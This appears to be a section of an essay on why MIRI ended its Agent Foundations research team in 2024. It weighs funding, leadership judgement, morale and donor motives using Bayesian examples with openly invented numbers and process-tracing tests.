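MIRI's savings may have helped bring about the change. In the discussion of *MIRI’s 2025 fundraiser*, Sabien wrote that MIRI doesn't usually have a fixed sum to divide. It has a core administration to pay for, a pool of money it can allocate fairly freely, and allies who might fund a particular project. Leaders in that position can drop a programme without asking anyone. An institute that depended on a yearly grant for agent foundations would have had to persuade its funder first or lose the income. Some poorer groups may therefore be continuing their research even though their leaders have the same doubts.

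### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule helps clarify what we can learn from MIRI's reserves. You multiply each explanation's starting probability by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, then scale the results to add up to 100%. The numbers below are all invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose MIRI gave up the research either because it was short of money or because its leaders judged that the research would not succeed in time, and that these explanations start out equally likely. MIRI had more than two years of reserves when the team left. Suppose also that 5% of organisations that cut a programme because of a shortage have that much money, compared with 50% of those that cut one for some other reason. Reserves that large are then ten times as likely if the leaders' judgement was the reason as if a shortage was, so the probability that it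 was their judgement rises from 50% to 91%.

This looks impressive only because the example left out every other explanation. MIRI might have dropped the research because it had found a new audience, because morale was low, because its founders' prior beliefs had settled the question, or because its leaders hoped to attract donors. Any of these could have happened while its reserves were healthy. The next table gives the shortage 50% again and divides the rest equally among the other explanations.

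| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of such reserves if true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of money | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| Leaders' judgement | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| New audience | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Low morale | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Founders' prior beliefs | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Hope of future donors | 10% | 50% | 18% |

A funding shortage remains as poor an explanation as before, but judgement reaches a probability of only 18%, the same as each of its other rivals. Even if an audit of MIRI's accounts made you certain that it had the money, judgement would still be no more likely than low morale.

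The 5% is debatable too. A careful organisation makes cuts before it is in trouble, and MIRI aimed to keep two years of spending in reserve. If 20% of organisations that cut a programme because of a shortage still have that much money, the probability that a shortage caused MIRI's cut is 29%. Other facts lower that probability, such as MIRI's hiring and its new office lease.

### Process tracing

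Historians and political scientists often have to explain an event that happened only once. One of their methods is process tracing, in which the investigator works out what traces each explanation should have left and then looks for them. David Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) teaches the method with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears from its stable at night and its trainer is found dead. Holmes notices that the stable's dog did not bark. It would have barked at a stranger, so the visitor was someone it knew.

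Collier describes four kinds of test, which differ in what it means for an explanation to pass or fail:

- A straw in the wind makes an explanation slightly more or less likely and settles nothing.
- An explanation has to pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does not confirm it. The idea that a stranger took the horse fails a hoop test, because the dog was quiet.
- A smoking gun confirms an explanation if you find it. If you don't, the explanation is only somewhat weaker.
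- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others.

Collier warns against taking these categories rigidly, and a 2019 addendum recommends newer methods that treat them as matters of degree. In Bayesian terms, a hoop test looks for evidence that is almost certain if the explanation is true, and a smoking-gun test looks for evidence you would hardly ever see if it were false. The addendum also credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with the point that rival explanations need not exclude one another. The worked example did not allow for this. MIRI's leaders could have judged the research too slow, been miserable about it, and noticed a new audience, all in the same year.

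Here is roughly what each explanation would lead us to expect at MIRI if it were the main cause.

| Explanation | Timing | Direction | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' judgement | Hope fades after poor results or faster AI progress, and before the cut | Away from any research that looks too slow | Internal assessments that match the public reasons |
| New audience | No retreat from research before 2023 | Towards public communication | Plans based on the public's reaction |
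| Low morale | The cut comes when spirits are lowest | Away from the disappointing work, towards almost anything else | Signs that leaders chose a new plan mainly for relief |
| Founders' prior beliefs | Little connection with new evidence | Towards what the founders already believed | No account of what would change their minds |
| Hope of future donors | Shortly before an appeal for money | Towards work that likely donors already support | Conversations with donors before the decision |

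### Testing the rivals

The new audience can't be the whole explanation, because MIRI dates the start of its retreat from research to late 2020 and 2021, at least a year before ChatGPT. But MIRI was giving up its 2017 directions then. The Agent Foundations team left only after the audience had appeared, so the audience may well have affected when the team left and what replaced it. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon gives both causes, saying that MIRI had become less hopeful about technical solutions and more hopeful about communication.

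Someone who appears to work for MIRI wrote in the discussion of Bourgon's update that they would be "much less gung-ho" about government intervention if they expected researchers to solve alignment in time, so a receptive public doesn't fully explain this person's support, at least. If we thought the early retreat four times as likely if judgement drove the change as if a new audience did, the equal odds in the worked example would become four to one in favour of judgement. A new audience also doesn't explain why MIRI parted with a team it could afford to keep while it built another.

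Low morale has the opposite problem with timing. Morale at MIRI seems to have been lowest in 2021 and 2022, when the team stayed the same size. By the time MIRI decided to part with the team, its leaders had found something they were more hopeful about. Low morale could still have had a delayed effect, since people worn out by one kind of work may drop it as soon as they see an alternative. It is also hard to separate from a judgement that the research was unpromising, because disappointing results would cause both. It would help to know whether more cheerful colleagues with the same information reached the same conclusion. Some of MIRI's staff were more optimistic than Soares, but nobody has published what they thought of the Agent Foundations team's prospects.

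The case for the founders' prior beliefs comes mainly from critics of their 2025 book. Clara Collier, who reviewed it in *Asterisk* magazine, wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares are "persistently unable to update their priors". Yudkowsky had long doubted neural networks, but when they became the dominant approach to AI, MIRI's conclusions stayed the same. Sabien replied that the type of AI was never crucial. That may be a good defence of the argument, but in making it Sabien also concedes that one of the biggest surprises in the history of AI hardly affected what MIRI believed about the danger.

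That belief is different from the one that matters here, though. Yudkowsky has thought since the early 2000s that smarter-than-human AI is dangerous by default, and MIRI has pursued several different agendas on that basis. A belief that stayed the same for twenty years can't explain why the team left in 2024 rather than 2016. Yudkowsky and Soares also expanded the 2017 research directions for nearly three years before giving up on them, which would have been unlikely if they had always been pessimistic about research. It seems more likely that their beliefs affected how they read the evidence. Someone who started out less sure that alignment requires deep theory might have seen the same slow progress and asked the team to work on something easier.

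The timing is consistent with MIRI having given up the research in the hope of attracting future donors. In her communications strategy of May 2024, Duleba announced that MIRI would be raising funds later that year for the first time in five years, and the agent-foundations team left a month later. We would expect this sequence if MIRI had been tidying up its programme before asking for money, but also if its reserves were shrinking and the two events were unrelated, so it is only weak evidence.

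The direction of the change fits that explanation less well. In 2024, running experiments on language models would probably have been the easiest way to please the field's largest funder, and Thiergart was already asking for more staff to do experimental work. MIRI chose instead to campaign for a worldwide shutdown of the most advanced AI development. Duleba wrote that several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and stay within the range of acceptable opinion, and that MIRI had decided against it. One reason she gave was that other organisations were already taking the moderate approach, leaving room for a more candid one. A charity looking for its own group of donors might reason the same way, but that would be a risky way to replace lost income.

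Yudkowsky's public remarks also suggest that donors weren't behind the change. In his *Bankless* interview in February 2023, he said he wasn't quite sure what MIRI would do with another $50 million. It was keeping its last very large cryptocurrency donation in reserve until it found something helpful to spend it on. This was before MIRI announced any change, and it suggests that MIRI was short of promising ideas rather than money. However, promising not to waste donations is also a way to attract them. By his own account, Yudkowsky had gone against a donor's plans in 2001, when he told the institute's main backer, who had been paying it to speed up AI, that alignment might be a problem.

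Money later limited the size of MIRI's new programme, but MIRI gave no sign of reconsidering its direction. According to *MIRI’s 2025 fundraiser*, the communications team didn't know in December 2025 whether it would hire one or two people or many more, partly because of its budget. MIRI expected to spend a lot of time on fundraising in 2026, until two large gifts made that unnecessary.

The leaders' judgement best explains the timing and direction of the change. They lost hope after years of disappointing results, gave up their own favourite programme first, and cut the agent-foundations work after GPT-4 had shortened some of their timelines. Sabien's impression was that MIRI first asks whether something is worth doing and then how to find the resources. This evidence isn't conclusive, because leaders who had acted for other reasons could have given the same explanation in public, and MIRI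 has published little about its internal deliberations.

### The missing documents

The most useful missing record is of the process that took up much of Demski's research time in the first half of 2024. MIRI's leaders presumably discussed what the team had achieved and what else it might do. Notes from those meetings that estimated how many years the research needed would strongly support the public explanation. Any notes that compared how donors would react to each option would be nearly conclusive evidence that the hope of future gifts influenced the decision.

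Readers of *MIRI updates* asked for a postmortem on the agent-foundations work and one on the 2013 decision to concentrate on technical research. MIRI doesn't seem to have published either. The closest thing to an inside account in that discussion is an employee's comment that MIRI's leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The employee was glad the research existed, and said MIRI was still open to alignment projects with high expected value, whether or not they depended on a pause. Another reader asked what kind of project would qualify, and whether MIRI was setting an especially high bar for alignment research. Nobody answered, so we don't know what standard the team failed to meet.

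MIRI's correspondence with funders is also missing. A commenter in another online discussion listed MIRI among the groups that could not get money from Open Philanthropy, but did not say whether MIRI had applied. The hope of attracting other donors would be a more plausible motive if MIRI was refused money in 2022, and a less plausible one if it never asked.

The absence of a document is evidence only if we would expect to see the document had it existed. Charities rarely publish board papers or letters from donors, so we would not expect to see any, whatever had happened. But a fundraising appeal has to be public to work. MIRI ran no formal fundraiser in 2023 or 2024. In its December 2024 update, it asked for donations but said it had no urgent need of them. This is some evidence that MIRI was not in a hurry to use its new direction to raise money.

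### How good a comparison case is MIRI?

MIRI's leaders, not its researchers, decided to change the agenda. MIRI described Soares and Yudkowsky as having "sponsored" the team, and Sabien wrote that projects there only have a chance when somebody with a clear vision owns them. By 2024 both sponsors had lost hope in the work. MIRI's own funding was secure, but for the researchers the change was a funding shock, much like losing a grant because the foundation's director has changed their mind. MIRI is therefore a case of change without funding pressure only if the agenda in question is the leaders' and not the researchers'.

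Those two leaders also hold the unusual belief that people at their present level of ability should not attempt technical alignment at all. A typical research director who lost faith in one theory would probably try another, or move the staff to something more practical. So even if we knew that the leaders' judgement explained the whole decision, we would learn little about what other directors do when they can afford to choose.

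MIRI's reserves were also falling, so it is a weaker example of a financially secure organisation than its bank balance suggests. The fairest comparison may be with MIRI's own past. In December 2020, with the same two senior figures and only 1.2 years of runway, it kept the Agent Foundations team. It parted with the team three and a half years later, when it had more than twice the runway, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a shortage of money had driven the decision. But much else had changed in the meantime, including AI's abilities and the public's interest in AI, so this isn't a proper natural experiment. MIRI had also just ended its largest programme in 2020, which may have saved enough money that it didn't need to cut the team.

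MIRI's change is limited evidence about prosaic alignment because MIRI did not switch to experiments on current models. Duleba wrote that MIRI now put policy, communications and technical governance ahead of technical alignment research in general. To learn whether prosaic alignment wins on its merits, we would want to see a theory group with secure funding compare both approaches and choose experiments. MIRI's leaders instead doubted that either approach would be ready in time.

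### The argument from MIRI's unspent money

In an online discussion about neglected approaches to AI safety, a commenter used MIRI's savings as evidence against the research. The commenter argued that MIRI had plenty of money saved and could have kept funding technical research, but that its leaders had judged it not worth funding. MIRI had been the first to pay for such research, and the commenter thought its leaders' experience should carry some weight when people propose other approaches.

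The argument has some merit, because a decision to drop a programme is more informative if the organisation could have kept it. To take another example with invented numbers, suppose you think a programme has a 50% chance of being worthwhile. A well-funded institute would drop it 30% of the time if it were worthwhile and 80% of the time if it weren't. If you hear that the institute has dropped it, your estimate that it was worthwhile should fall to 27%. An institute that is nearly broke might drop it 90% of the time if it were worthwhile and 95% if it weren't, so your estimate should fall only to 49%.

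But the commenter overstated what MIRI had done by writing that it had stopped all funding of safety research. MIRI was still supporting a small amount of alignment research at the end of 2025. And "not worth funding" could mean either that the research was worthless or that it was less valuable than the alternatives. Even with money in the bank, MIRI would drop good research if it thought the same money and attention would do more good elsewhere. The employee who was glad that the team's research existed evidently did not think it worthless.

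Outsiders have limited evidence about how far to trust the leaders' judgement. Sabien wrote that when people at MIRI privately estimate a project's chance of working out, they seem "actually pretty calibrated". This would be good evidence if outsiders could check those private estimates. The estimates they can check are less encouraging. Garrabrant's forecasts of public progress in 2018, for example, were all too high. These forecasts suggest that people close to the research could misjudge it, though they don't show that Soares and Yudkowsky were too pessimistic in 2024.

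A second commenter replied, rightly, that the leaders' verdict covered only the work MIRI had paid for, not other lines of theory. MIRI's leaders knew a great deal about the work of Garrabrant, Demski and their colleagues, so their decision is some evidence about how soon that work would be useful. It is much weaker evidence about a theory they had not looked at. Their wider argument about time could still apply to such a theory, but anyone can assess that argument directly, without relying on MIRI's reputation, much as the second commenter advised.

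### Leaders with money, researchers without it

The leaders changed course while they had funding, and Demski and Eisenstat kept to their subject after losing their salaries. Together, the two cases are better evidence than either alone that money did not decide what people worked on. If it had, we would expect the leaders to have stayed with the research they could afford and the researchers to have left it for something easier to fund. The people we can follow in both groups seem to have done what they believed in.

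These cases still don't show that money has little influence. They attract attention because research stopped while funding was secure, or continued after funding was lost. To measure the influence of money, we would also need to count the groups that had secure funding and carried on, and the people who lost their funding and stopped, like Kettnaker. Demski and Eisenstat also found new funders within about a year, too soon to show what they would have done without any.

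The contrast also shows that the evidence about agent foundations did not point clearly in one direction. The leaders and the researchers had worked in the same organisation and seen much of the same research and progress in AI. Each side also had reasons to lean one way, since the researchers had spent years learning skills most useful in this field, and the leaders had a new campaign to build. When Demski left, he thought that confusion about basic concepts, such as human values, was still the main thing holding up progress in AI safety. He admitted that it was hard to explain convincingly how even public research would make the future better. Soares and Yudkowsky could have agreed with him on both points. They disagreed with him about whether, with perhaps only a few years left, clearing up the confusion was still a good use of MIRI's time.
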